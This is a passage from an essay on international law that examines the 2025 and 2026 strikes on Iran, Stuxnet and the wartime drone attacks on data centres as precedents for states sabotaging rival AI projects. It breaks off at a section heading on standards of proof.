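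Evidence that Iran had decided to build a weapon was much weaker. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies published their assessment that Iran was not building one and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. The agencies thought that Iran could make bomb-grade uranium within days but was at least a year from fitting a warhead to a missile. In June President Trump told reporters that he didn't care what his intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, had said. Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to finish one. That claim concerned Iran's capability and left open whether it had decided to build a weapon.

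Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, military bases, commanders and scientists. The United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Mekay (2025), in *Airstrikes on Iran*, an International Bar Association article, noted that the two governments had disclosed little intelligence.

The Brussels Times' *European silence on US-Iran tensions exposes cracks in UN Charter defence* summarises the two justifications in Israel's letter to the Security Council. Israel said that it was not starting a war, because attacks by Iran's allied militias meant it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. It also said that the strikes were a last resort to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, taken in "the last window of opportunity", which uses the contextual sense of imminence.

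The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025) put the nuclear programme first. It described the operation as collective self-defence of Israel, aimed at destroying Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It cited no intelligence and did not mention the IAEA board's finding, which was the best public evidence the United States had. Instead it listed Iran's hostile acts since 1979 and argued that nobody could believe such a government's claims of peaceful intentions. A state could make the same argument against any long-standing enemy, whatever that enemy was building.

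Some specialists took Israel's legal case for attacking Iran in 2025 seriously. Michael Schmitt, a leading American scholar of the law of war, was open to the idea that the attack was lawful anticipatory self-defence. Two Israeli law professors, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, thought that an Iranian bomb was not imminent enough to justify the attack on that ground, but that Israel was still responding to the attacks Iran's allies had begun in October 2023. Shany and Cohen recall both views in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026). Most other lawyers were critical, including the scholars whose petition warned of states acting as judge, jury and executioner.

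### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. They said that Iran had been rebuilding its nuclear programme and rapidly adding missiles. Eight months earlier, Trump had said that the June strikes "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites, though other accounts at the time suggested that Iran could recover within months.

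After the first attack, in June 2025, Iran restricted the IAEA's access, and the agency could no longer verify what had happened to the enriched uranium. A bombing raid can therefore make it harder to check both the claim used to justify it and later claims about the target's capabilities. An AI laboratory that survived sabotage would presumably also become more secretive, leaving its rival with less information when deciding whether to strike again.

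The American explanation changed several times in the first days. According to Shany and Cohen, the American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, treated 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks. Trump said Iran was going to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested Iran might have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, then backed away from the remark. The White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

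The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) gave the justification that lasted. In it, the United States called the war "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that the June letter had described, and said it was protecting its forces, its allies and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The two letters are of similar length, but the word "nuclear" appears fourteen times in the June letter and three times in the March one.

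On 21 April Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, set out the argument in full in the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which takes its title from the American name for the operation. It runs as follows:

1. Iran and its allied militias attacked American forces well over 100 times between 2021 and 2024, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel twice in 2024.
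2. These attacks created armed conflicts between Iran and each of the two countries.
3. A conflict ends only when fighting has stopped in a stable and lasting way. The ceasefire of June 2025 was a pause for negotiations, which failed while all sides planned for more fighting.
4. In a conflict that has not ended, a state need not show that a new attack is imminent, or test again whether force is necessary and proportionate.

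Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He added that the war would meet the tests of necessity and proportionality anyway, given the scale of the Iranian threat. UKLFI, a British group of lawyers who support Israel, also defends the operations as part of a decades-long conflict.

The reply in Just Security first points out that Trump had announced an "Official END" to the June war, and that in October 2025 the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended. The reply also objects that Rubinstein mixes two bodies of law. Lawyers set a very low bar for what counts as an armed conflict, perhaps as low as the capture of a single soldier, so that the Geneva Conventions protect people as soon as fighting starts. If meeting that bar also freed a state from the limits on going to war, those limits would mean very little. Russia and Ukraine had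 been in conflict since 2014, and nobody thinks this made the 2022 invasion lawful.

Rubinstein's main authority for the fourth step was a 2016 speech by a predecessor, Brian Egan. Egan was discussing armed groups. He said that a state which had lawfully begun to use force did not have to show imminence again before each strike, but he did not say that it could ignore necessity and proportionality. The reply adds that Iran's two barrages of 2024 followed Israeli attacks, that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025, and that Omani mediators expected talks to resume the week after the bombing began.

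The critics have the stronger argument. Rubinstein's account of how wars end is plausible, since ceasefires do fail, but his fourth step takes a definition that lawyers wrote to protect prisoners and civilians and uses it for a quite different purpose. The Security Council also rejected a similar argument in 1951, when Egypt was blocking ships bound for Israel through the Suez Canal on the ground that the two countries were still at war. The Council answered that after nearly two and a half years of armistice, neither country could reasonably claim to be an active belligerent. The gap between the two wars on Iran was only eight months, which helps the American case a little.

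Most lawyers have reached the same conclusion about the 2026 war. Schmitt, who had been open to the Israeli case the year before, wrote with two colleagues shortly before the attack that no similar justification remained. The American Society of International Law called the attack unprovoked in its *Presidential Statement Regarding the Use of Force Against Iran* (2026). The Institut de Droit International (2026), an association of eminent international lawyers, issued a declaration on the war and recalled its 2003 declaration on the use of force and its 2022 declaration on Ukraine.

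The fighting has since died down without a settlement. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reported an agreement to stop tit-for-tat attacks in the summer, but the United States bombed Iran for two days in July (Dominican Republic Post, *US-Iran war*, 2026). In early November Trump told CNN that new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). On 25 November the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* said the two sides were still in contact through Qatari mediators but not negotiating directly.

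The legal dispute is also unresolved. In mid-November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued in a newspaper article that a forecast of future danger does not justify self-defence, and EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026) noted that no court had ruled on the strikes. In 2004 an Iranian defence minister suggested that the United States was not the only country that could carry out preventive operations, but Iran, which has been the target of two such operations, now defends the strict reading of Article 51.

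### From a nuclear threat to an unfinished war

Israel's position changed little between the two attacks, since it had cited an existing conflict from the start. The United States said in June 2025 that it had acted to stop a weapon, but by April 2026 it was also saying that the conflict had been continuous.

The United States claimed self-defence against attacks that it said had already happened. It did not ask other states to accept that a feared capability justifies an attack, which helps the rule against preventive force in one respect. Under the reasoning in paragraph 186 of the Nicaragua judgment, a state that appeals to an exception within a rule confirms the rule, although critics such as Khachatryan think that self-defence now survives only in name. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply to Shany and Cohen, observes that neither government has set out a doctrine that it would let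 other states use. A state that wanted to disable an AI project could not point to any new right that Washington had claimed for everyone.

But the change also made the capability claim legally unnecessary. If a war is already under way, an attacker can justify a strike by pointing to that war instead of proving that its enemy is close to a weapon, so nobody has to test the secret intelligence.

The argument that an ongoing conflict is enough to justify a strike, without reference to the rules on starting to use force, is older than Rubinstein. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein defended the Osirak raid on the ground that Israel and Iraq were still at war, because Iraq had never signed an armistice after the 1948 war. The Security Council condemned the raid anyway. More recently, Israel's war in Gaza seems to have been the only case in which a state made this argument.

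The American argument of 2026 would be most useful to rivals with a history of violence. North and South Korea signed an armistice in 1953 but no peace treaty, and either could call an attack on the other's data centre part of an unfinished war. India and Pakistan have fought often enough to try a similar claim. The argument would be much harder to use for the United States and China, the two countries that dominate AI, because they have not fought each other since the Korean War, unless one of them began to describe years of hacking as armed attacks.

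Rubinstein wrote in a footnote that the last effective opportunity to defend a population from a nuclear attack by Iran "or other rogue regime" would come before that regime had the weapon. In the main text, he listed factors a government should consider when judging imminence, including the weapon's destructive power, the conduct of the state concerned and the likelihood of later chances to act. He also wrote that secrecy "magnifies the potential danger", because other states may lack the intelligence or the opportunity to protect themselves in time.

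Advocates of sabotaging AI projects make almost the same argument about superintelligence. The passage is about nuclear weapons, and the United States did not base its case on it. Still, it treats a lack of evidence as a reason for worry, and a government with no intelligence to support its claims could quote it as easily as one with plenty.

Collective self-defence raised a smaller problem, because under the Nicaragua judgment the victim of an attack must ask for help, and a late request counts against the helper. The June 2025 letter and the March letter both mention close coordination with Israel but no request. Of the three American texts, only the April 2026 statement says that Israel had asked. Israel plainly welcomed the help, so the omission probably reflects careless drafting more than a missing request. Still, a state that said it was disabling an AI project for its allies would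 do well to produce their request on the first day.

### Counting the reactions

At the Security Council's meeting on 22 June 2025, the day of the American strikes, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the strikes were lawful, and Iran denied it too. Only Israel clearly supported them. The G7 had affirmed Israel's right to defend itself a week earlier.

For 2026, Shany and Cohen name fourteen states and describe what each government said. Their positions fall into five groups.

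| Position on the 2026 attack | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Supported it outright | Albania, Australia, Canada, Ukraine | 4 |
| Supported its aims or opposed Iran, without judging legality | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand | 4 |
| Criticised its legality but defended it or blamed Iran for the escalation | Belgium, France | 2 |
| Rejected it as unlawful | Italy, Spain | 2 |
| Condemned it outright | China, Russia | 2 |

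Eight of the fourteen did not criticise the attack on legal grounds. The list gives mostly Western examples and does not represent the UN's 193 members. Dialogue Initiatives' *A War Without Rules* adds Norway and Switzerland to the governments that called the attack illegal. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response, and Shany and Cohen say that reactions outside the West were generally more critical. Belgium is hard to classify because its foreign minister said that the operation did not comply with international norms, while its defence minister called it absolutely justified and left the legal question to lawyers.

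The Security Council's resolution of 12 March condemned only Iran's attacks on its neighbours, which hit airports, hotels and some data centres. Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) objects that nobody can judge a counter-attack without considering the attack before it. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, condemned both the US-Israeli attack and Iran's attacks.

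### A changed rule, sympathy or fear?

Governments may have reacted mildly in 2026 because they no longer believe in the rule, disliked Iran, or feared the United States. Their statements and actions give some evidence for each explanation.

If the rule had changed, one would expect governments to call the attack lawful, but hardly any did. *War over law*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, finds that no European leader argued that the war was legal. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect and that "this is not the time to lecture our partners and allies". The Dutch foreign minister said that international law was not the only framework one could apply. Both were setting the rule aside without proposing a different one.

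The same governments also continued to apply the rule to Russia. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) notes that Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Canada had voted that same week for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine. A government that really accepted preventive attacks would have to accept them from an adversary too, and there is no sign that any of these would.

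Canada and Australia came closest to approving prevention itself. Both said, in nearly identical words, that they supported the United States in acting to keep Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Neither said that this aim made the attack legal, but a lawyer looking for signs of a new exception to the ban on force would start with their statements.

Sympathy for Iran's enemies explains much of what governments said about the war. The Iranian government had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, and Shany and Cohen think it lost much of its legitimacy abroad. They compare the mood to that of 1999, when many people judged NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia illegal but legitimate. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) rejects the comparison because the United States and Israel neither presented the war as a way to stop atrocities nor sought international endorsement. That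 is a fair criticism of the legal argument, but it does not show that sympathy had no influence on what governments said.

In June 2025 the Gulf states condemned Israel's attack on Iran as a breach of international law. Eight months later, in 2026, with Iranian missiles landing on their territory, they condemned Iran. The shift presumably reflected their changed circumstances rather than a new view of Article 2(4).

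Fear of the attacker is harder to prove, since few governments admit to it. The best evidence comes from June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran within nine days of each other. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia condemned the Israeli strikes but expressed only "deep concern" about the American ones. The Arab League and the Organization of Islamic Cooperation criticised the American bombing without naming the United States. The comparison is imperfect, because Israel had killed commanders and scientists across Iran, whereas the United States hit only three nuclear sites. But the choice of targets does not easily explain why the two organisations left out the attacker's name.

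In 2026 PBS suggested that governments that kept quiet about the first strikes were perhaps mindful of Trump. He threatened to punish Spain for its legal position, which most lawyers shared, and the European Union declared its solidarity with Spain. European governments also have reason to keep quiet because they need American help against Russia.

Sympathy and fear together explain most of the pattern, and a change in the rule explains very little. This is only partly reassuring, because a government that wants to attack cares about how others will respond, and it can learn from 2026 that a powerful state that attacks an unpopular one will probably get away with it.

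An attack on an AI project in China or the United States would differ from these strikes. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and none could seriously damage the American homeland, although Syrian and Iranian missiles could reach Israel. If the United States struck a Chinese data centre, smaller countries would have reasons to fear both sides when commenting on it, and many depend on China for trade. The mild reactions to the attacks on Iran are therefore poor evidence of how the world would respond to such a strike. They are better evidence of how it would respond if a large power attacked a project in a small state with few allies.

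### The four signs

Attacks on suspected weapons programmes have become more frequent. The gaps between these five attacks were 17 years, 9 years, 18 years and eight months, but the last gap separates two rounds of the same dispute and is weak evidence of how states in general behave. The practice has not spread to the countries that worry opponents of preventive action. Outside wars already under way, only Israel, the United States, Britain and France have openly bombed such programmes, with Britain and France joining American strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018. Russia, China and North Korea have not followed these examples in 45 years. Perhaps they did not want to, or perhaps they had no suitable target, and we cannot tell which from the record.

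States have mostly reused their own justifications. The American letter of March 2026 cites the letter of June 2025 and builds on it, so the earlier attack made the later one easier for the same government to explain. The understanding of imminence as a last window of opportunity has spread more widely. According to the reply to Shany and Cohen, Britain, Australia and Israel have all advanced it. Any of them could apply it to AI, where the case for preventive action rests entirely on the claim that the window is closing.

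Condemnation is weaker than it was in 1981, but it has not declined steadily. The strike on Al-Kibar in 2007 drew less protest than the attacks on Iran in either 2025 or 2026. The 1981 strike on Osirak may also be an unusual starting point, because the United States voted against Israel then and has since more often used its veto to protect it. A better measure might be whether governments call an attack illegal when nothing compels them to, and by that measure several European states responded poorly in 2026.

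Attackers have largely stopped hiding their strikes. Israel kept quiet about its attack on al-Kibar for more than ten years, but it announced both attacks on Iran as they began. Such openness can confirm the rule against force if the attacker pleads an exception, and the United States and Israel did write to the Security Council. But Trump has also said that he does not need international law and that only his own morality limits his power. Rubinstein's full legal argument appeared almost two months after the bombing began, too late to influence the decision to start the war. Leonardo Borlini, a lawyer at Bocconi University in Milan, warns in *The Iran Strike and the Erosion of the Prohibition* that tacit acceptance could break a restraint that had largely survived as a taboo, even though states had breached it before.

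## Stuxnet and later attacks on computing infrastructure

Four of the five raids on suspected weapons programmes were open, but sabotage of an AI project would more likely begin covertly. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. It was preventive, since nobody claimed that Iran was about to attack, and the states behind it kept it secret. It is therefore a fair test of the view that a covert breach leaves the rules on force unharmed.

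### A third option

Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, reconstructs the origins of Stuxnet from journalists' accounts. An American attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was politically impossible after the invasion of Iraq. President George W. Bush could back an Israeli air raid, or continue with talks that might fail and would not reassure Israel. He reportedly told his staff that he needed a third option, and the military's Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation. The United States and Israel spent several years preparing it, and President Obama expanded it. The worm made centrifuges spin at speeds that broke them while the control room showed recordings of normal readings.

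Managers at the plant blamed human error. That kept the operation secret, but it also meant Iran could not have taken the damage as a warning, which is how advocates of MAIM want early sabotage to work.

A programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz and spread across the internet, and it became publicly known in 2010. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had made it. In the legal analysis *Cyber operations as nuclear counterproliferation measures*, Roscini (2014) still called the evidence circumstantial at best and noted that no state had openly accepted responsibility.

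The damage is also uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) calculates that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. It suggests the worm as a possible cause because Iran's centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the claim that Stuxnet stalled the nuclear programme easy to refute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. It quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily.

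The growth of the stock does not show how much Iran would have had without the worm. Stuxnet may also have achieved its other aim by helping to persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz at the time. But the United States bombed the plant in June 2025, so the sabotage at most postponed an air raid. A short delay might be worth more in an AI race, where the leaders may be only months apart. But a state would probably have to sabotage a rival repeatedly to keep it behind, and each operation would add to the risk of exposure.

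### Why no government formally called it force

Lawyers had less trouble classifying Stuxnet than governments did. An international group of experts wrote the Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. Its lead author, Michael Schmitt, told The Washington Times (2013) that the group unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force but disagreed about whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack.

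Roscini also concludes that Stuxnet was a use of force if it caused physical damage, and that it was unlawful. It was not self-defence, because making a nuclear weapon is not an armed attack. It could not be a countermeasure either, because countermeasures must stop short of force and because, in his view, Iran's failure to keep its nuclear obligations did not legally injure the United States or Israel. A state must also normally announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, which is hard to reconcile with secrecy. Roscini rejects a more lenient rule for gentler methods or worthy aims. A state that sabotaged an AI project would have an even weaker case, because its rival would have broken no comparable promise.

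No state formally accused another of an unlawful use of force over Stuxnet, but in September 2012 Iran's foreign minister called the cyberattack "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the principles of the UN Charter. He did not use the word "force". Five months later two diplomats at Iran's UN mission went further in The Christian Science Monitor's *View from Iran*, naming Stuxnet and quoting Article 2(4), the Charter's ban on the use of force. Their article was not a formal protest, but it shows that Iranian officials had thought of the argument.

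Some lawyers took the general silence as a sign that states had accepted a higher use-of-force threshold for cyber operations than for bombs. Roscini replies that silence cannot count as acceptance when no state has admitted the act or offered a legal reason for it. He lists other explanations for the silence. Iran's neighbours were probably pleased, nobody was sure what had happened or who had done it, and the Arab uprisings were taking up the world's attention. Some governments may also have wanted to keep the option of carrying out similar operations.

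Roscini is more persuasive on the legal question, and the secrecy view holds up well. Obama seems to have shared that view. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) quotes a *New York Times* report that he repeatedly worried that admitting to the use of cyberweapons "could enable other countries, terrorists or hackers to justify their own attacks". This is unusually direct evidence that a leader believed in the licence effect and ordered preventive sabotage anyway. He thought the danger lay in acknowledging the attack.

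### What Iran learned

In August 2012 someone wiped the data from tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The Hill's *Snowden file* puts the number at more than 30,000. In the same month attackers began a series of attacks on American banks, flooding their systems with traffic to put them out of service.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) attributed both the bank attacks and the Aramco attack to Iran in a top-secret paper of April 2013, prepared for a meeting with its British counterpart. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, passed the paper to The Intercept, which published it in February 2015. According to the NSA, intercepted communications indicated that the bank attacks were retaliation for "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" and that senior Iranian officials knew of them. The NSA described the Aramco attack as the first destructive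 one it had seen from Iran, and wrote that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others".

Many readers took the last remark to be about Stuxnet. Meister's *Wie man in den Wald ruft*, written for the German site Netzpolitik, reprints the passage, which instead links the remark to a similar attack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012. The NSA did not say in that passage who had carried out the April attack.

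Retaliation is the best explanation for the attacks on the banks. The NSA had evidence of the motive, and the targets were in a country that Iran blamed for sabotage. But "Western activities" could include sanctions or the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists as well as Stuxnet. Retaliation explains the Aramco attack less well, unless Iran was punishing Saudi Arabia as an American ally. Imitation is a better explanation for that attack, because Iran did the same kind of damage to the same industry four months after suffering it.

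Iran might have done all this anyway. It had enemies, a growing pool of skilled people, and earlier examples to study, such as the attacks that disrupted Estonian websites in 2007. Aanonsen cites scholars who think Stuxnet made offensive cyber operations a priority for Iran's security services. If they are right, Iran's new capability was partly a result of the sabotage. Iran's capability and the examples available to it both changed between 2010 and 2012, so the timing cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

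The NSA's account deserves some weight because the agency was writing in secret for a close ally and had little reason to exaggerate how much Western operations had provoked Iran. But the paper gives its conclusions without the intelligence behind them. The Council on Foreign Relations sees both retaliation and learning in the paper, and infers that Iranian officials had concluded, as American officials had, that not using such weapons would be too risky.

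Iran never offered Stuxnet as a justification. The two diplomats denied that Iran had ever carried out a cyberattack on the United States or retaliated in kind. They wanted a treaty against cyberattacks, and warned that American conduct would embolden hackers to target American companies and might provoke other countries to take countermeasures. If the NSA was right, Iran was already taking such countermeasures. Secrecy had kept Stuxnet out of legal argument but had not stopped Iran from learning from such attacks, which is roughly what one would expect from the research on covert action.

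### The UN's voluntary norm

In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty states, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, agreed on a list of voluntary norms for the use of computer technology. Under one of these norms, a state should not conduct or support operations contrary to its obligations under international law that intentionally damage critical infrastructure (such as power and water systems) or impair its service to the public. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over attacks on Ukraine's power grid, and Russia denied the charges.

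Later conduct has been no more encouraging. In January 2026 President Trump suggested that cyber operations had caused blackouts in Venezuela before American forces seized Nicolás Maduro. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) examined eleven cyber operations that followed the first Tallinn Manual of 2013 and found that states showed uneven interest in making the law clearer. Nobody can count the power stations that governments could have attacked but did not, so the norm against such attacks may have had more influence than the known cases suggest. Even so, the states most able to break it have kept the freedom to do so.

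The norm also prohibits only what international law already prohibits, so a government that considers its operation lawful can believe it is complying. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, part of an online legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, mentions only a "possible obligation" to leave other states' critical infrastructure alone. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, about a cyber operation against a power grid, the lack of destructive effects counts strongly against calling it an armed attack.

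A cloud data centre that runs banks and hospitals serves the public. The centrifuges at Natanz did not, and a closed cluster where a laboratory trains an unreleased model may not either. The norm would therefore offer least protection to the projects a rival would most want to sabotage. It also applies only to computer operations, so it did not cover the 2026 attacks on data centres, which used drones and missiles.

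### Drones over the cloud

At the start of March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Intercept describes these as the first deliberate attacks on private data centres in military history. Moffet and Travers (2026), of Queen's University Belfast, report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

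These were wartime attacks, not preventive action against an AI project. Amazon's centres sold ordinary cloud computing to customers across the Middle East, and Iran did not say that the centres were about to produce a dangerous system. The strikes are still evidence of how governments classify such buildings during a war.

Iran's reasons changed during the war:

| When | What Iran said it had hit | The reason it gave | What others said |
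|---|---|---|---|
| March | Amazon centres in the Emirates and Bahrain | The centres supported the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". | Amazon confirmed structural damage and outages. |
| April | Amazon in Bahrain, and Oracle in Dubai | The Amazon strike was retaliation for "assassinations". | Amazon reported disruption in Bahrain. The Emirates denied the Oracle strike. |
| July | Amazon in Bahrain, by cruise missile | It was retaliation for American strikes on the site of an unfinished nuclear power plant. | Amazon's public status page did not confirm a hit. |

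The Express Tribune's *Truce hopes fade as Iran conflict intensifies* (2026) reports the April claims, and Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai* reports the denial. Kamiar's *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports the July claim, and w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) gives the reason. Three days later, Iran claimed another strike on Amazon in Bahrain, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait, and Bahrain* (2026).

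In March Iran made a claim about what the buildings were used for, which somebody with access to them might have tested. By April it was citing what its enemies had done, and its case no longer depended on how the buildings were used. Like the American case for the war, Iran's case had shifted from a factual claim about the target to a grievance against the owner's side, which was harder to disprove.

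On 11 March, the semi-official Iranian news agency Tasnim also published a list of dozens of sites under the label "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including data centres owned by Microsoft and Google. American ownership seems to have been enough to put a building on the list. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blames Washington, arguing that it made investment in these centres a test of loyalty and then made them useful to the US military.

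In September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). MAIM's proposers were right that data centres are easy to damage. A government comparing the two cases would notice that a few drones did lasting harm, while the worm at Natanz took years to prepare and caused a short delay at best.

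### Computing that serves soldiers and civilians

The law on choosing targets during a war is separate from the law on starting one. A building is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Otherwise it is a civilian object and no one may attack it.

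Moffet and Travers find no public information to support Iran's claim about the Gulf centres and think that the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes. They know too little about the Tehran sites to reach a conclusion. They add that military use of a data centre would not by itself make an attack on it lawful, because a bomb cannot destroy one customer's servers and spare the rest. Hospitals, banks and water systems may depend on the same building, and an attacker has to weigh the harm to them against the military gain.

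Other lawyers interpret the law more favourably to the attacker. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that under the dominant view the whole building can become a military objective once it contributes effectively to military action. The attacker must still limit the harm to civilians. He added that cloud companies may not know what a given centre is supporting. A claim that a data centre serves the enemy's army, like a claim about a rival's AI, can therefore be impossible to check publicly, and sometimes even the owner could not settle it.

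This matters for AI laboratories because some of their products already have military uses. The American military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up air strikes on Iran. Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said such a site could become a lawful target if it was currently training a model for military operations. Past use would not be enough. In a war between the United States and China, each side could argue that the other's leading laboratories met this test.

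The same argument does not permit a strike before a war, because a state first needs a lawful reason to use force at all. But the word "purpose" refers to intended future use, and Moffet and Travers give the example of a centre under contract to host military AI. A government that wanted to strike a rival's laboratory could say that the laboratory's purpose was military dominance, and so use a forecast of capability in a test meant for present facts. Moffet and Travers want states to house military and civilian computing in separate buildings. That would make such claims easier to check, but it would also show an enemy which building to hit.

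### Covert and open attacks compared

The US government has become less secretive about cyber operations that support open war. In June 2025 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named Cyber Command among the forces that had supported the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites (DefenseScoop, 2025). In March 2026 he said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors at the start of the new war. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called his comments the most public acknowledgement yet of the command's role.

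| Sign of erosion | Covert cyber operations | Open attacks on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Similar acts become more frequent | Known disruptive attacks continued after 2010, but few did physical damage. | Several followed the first within five months, all in one war. |
| States reuse the justification | They usually deny the act, so there is none to reuse. | Iran moved from military use to retaliation. |
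| Condemnation weakens | It was weak from the start, and only Iran protested much over Stuxnet. | The Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours, but not the strikes on Iran. |
| Attackers stop hiding | Nobody had admitted to Stuxnet by late 2013. American generals now credit cyber forces in open wars. | Iran announced its attacks at once. |

For covert operations, the evidence that the ban on force is eroding comes mostly from what states do, since their statements still uphold it. A government that quietly sabotaged an AI project could probably expect a reaction as mild as the one to Stuxnet. Caine's remarks do not change this much, because he was describing support for bombing that the United States defended before the Security Council. An admission of peacetime sabotage would need its own justification.

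The open attacks are too recent and too closely tied to one war to reveal a trend. Governments that objected to Iran's missiles were defending the Emirates and Bahrain, and said little about whether a data centre deserves special protection. The fourth and most striking sign is that Iran claimed a strike on Oracle that the Emirates said had not happened, so it may have taken credit for damage it did not do. That suggests Iran expected the claim to frighten its enemies and was not much worried about the legal consequences, although a country already under bombardment has less to lose by making such a claim than one at peace.

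## Could shared evidence or prior authorisation limit the precedent?

A government that disabled a rival's AI project might want other states to treat the act as an exception. It would need a justification that outsiders could check and that another state could not use merely by asserting it. Governments have tried several ways of providing one, and people who work on AI policy have proposed others.

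### The photographs of October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October and ordered a naval "quarantine" to keep more weapons from arriving. Three days later the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Valerian Zorin, told the Security Council that the American evidence was fake. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed the council enlarged photographs and asked Zorin to persuade Cuba to admit a UN team.

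Zorin refused to look. He recalled, correctly, that Stevenson had shown the UN a misleading photograph during the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, though the CIA had misled Stevenson too. The new pictures were still convincing because the missiles already existed and experts from any country could recognise them. Publishing the pictures revealed little because the Soviet Union had known about the aircraft since shooting one down in 1960.

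Similar openness might have changed the reaction to Israel's raid on al-Kibar. If Israel had published photographs of the reactor on the day of the raid, governments that kept quiet would at least have been responding to evidence. But Israel had a reason to stay silent, because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate.

In 1962 the United States took its case for a quarantine of Cuba to the Organization of American States instead of claiming self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The organisation recommended action under a regional defence treaty, with no votes against. Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, later wrote that if "armed attack" covered threatening deployments, each state would decide for itself when to use force, and nobody could usefully criticise the decision. The United States had good reason to avoid such a rule, because it had its own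 nuclear missiles in Turkey, next to the Soviet Union.

The regional argument had weaknesses. Under the Charter, regional bodies need the Security Council's permission for enforcement action, and the Soviet Union, whose ships the navy was stopping, had never joined the treaty. Other governments could also reuse the argument. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, it cited a request from a small group of Caribbean states, and the General Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9. Still, a state that wants to copy the quarantine must first persuade a group of its neighbours, which is harder than acting on its own judgement.

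For AI, photographs would be poor evidence, because they would show a data centre's hardware but not what the chips are doing. No regional body with authority over security includes both the United States and China, so a government could seek regional approval only from friendly states.

### A standard of proof and a fuller report

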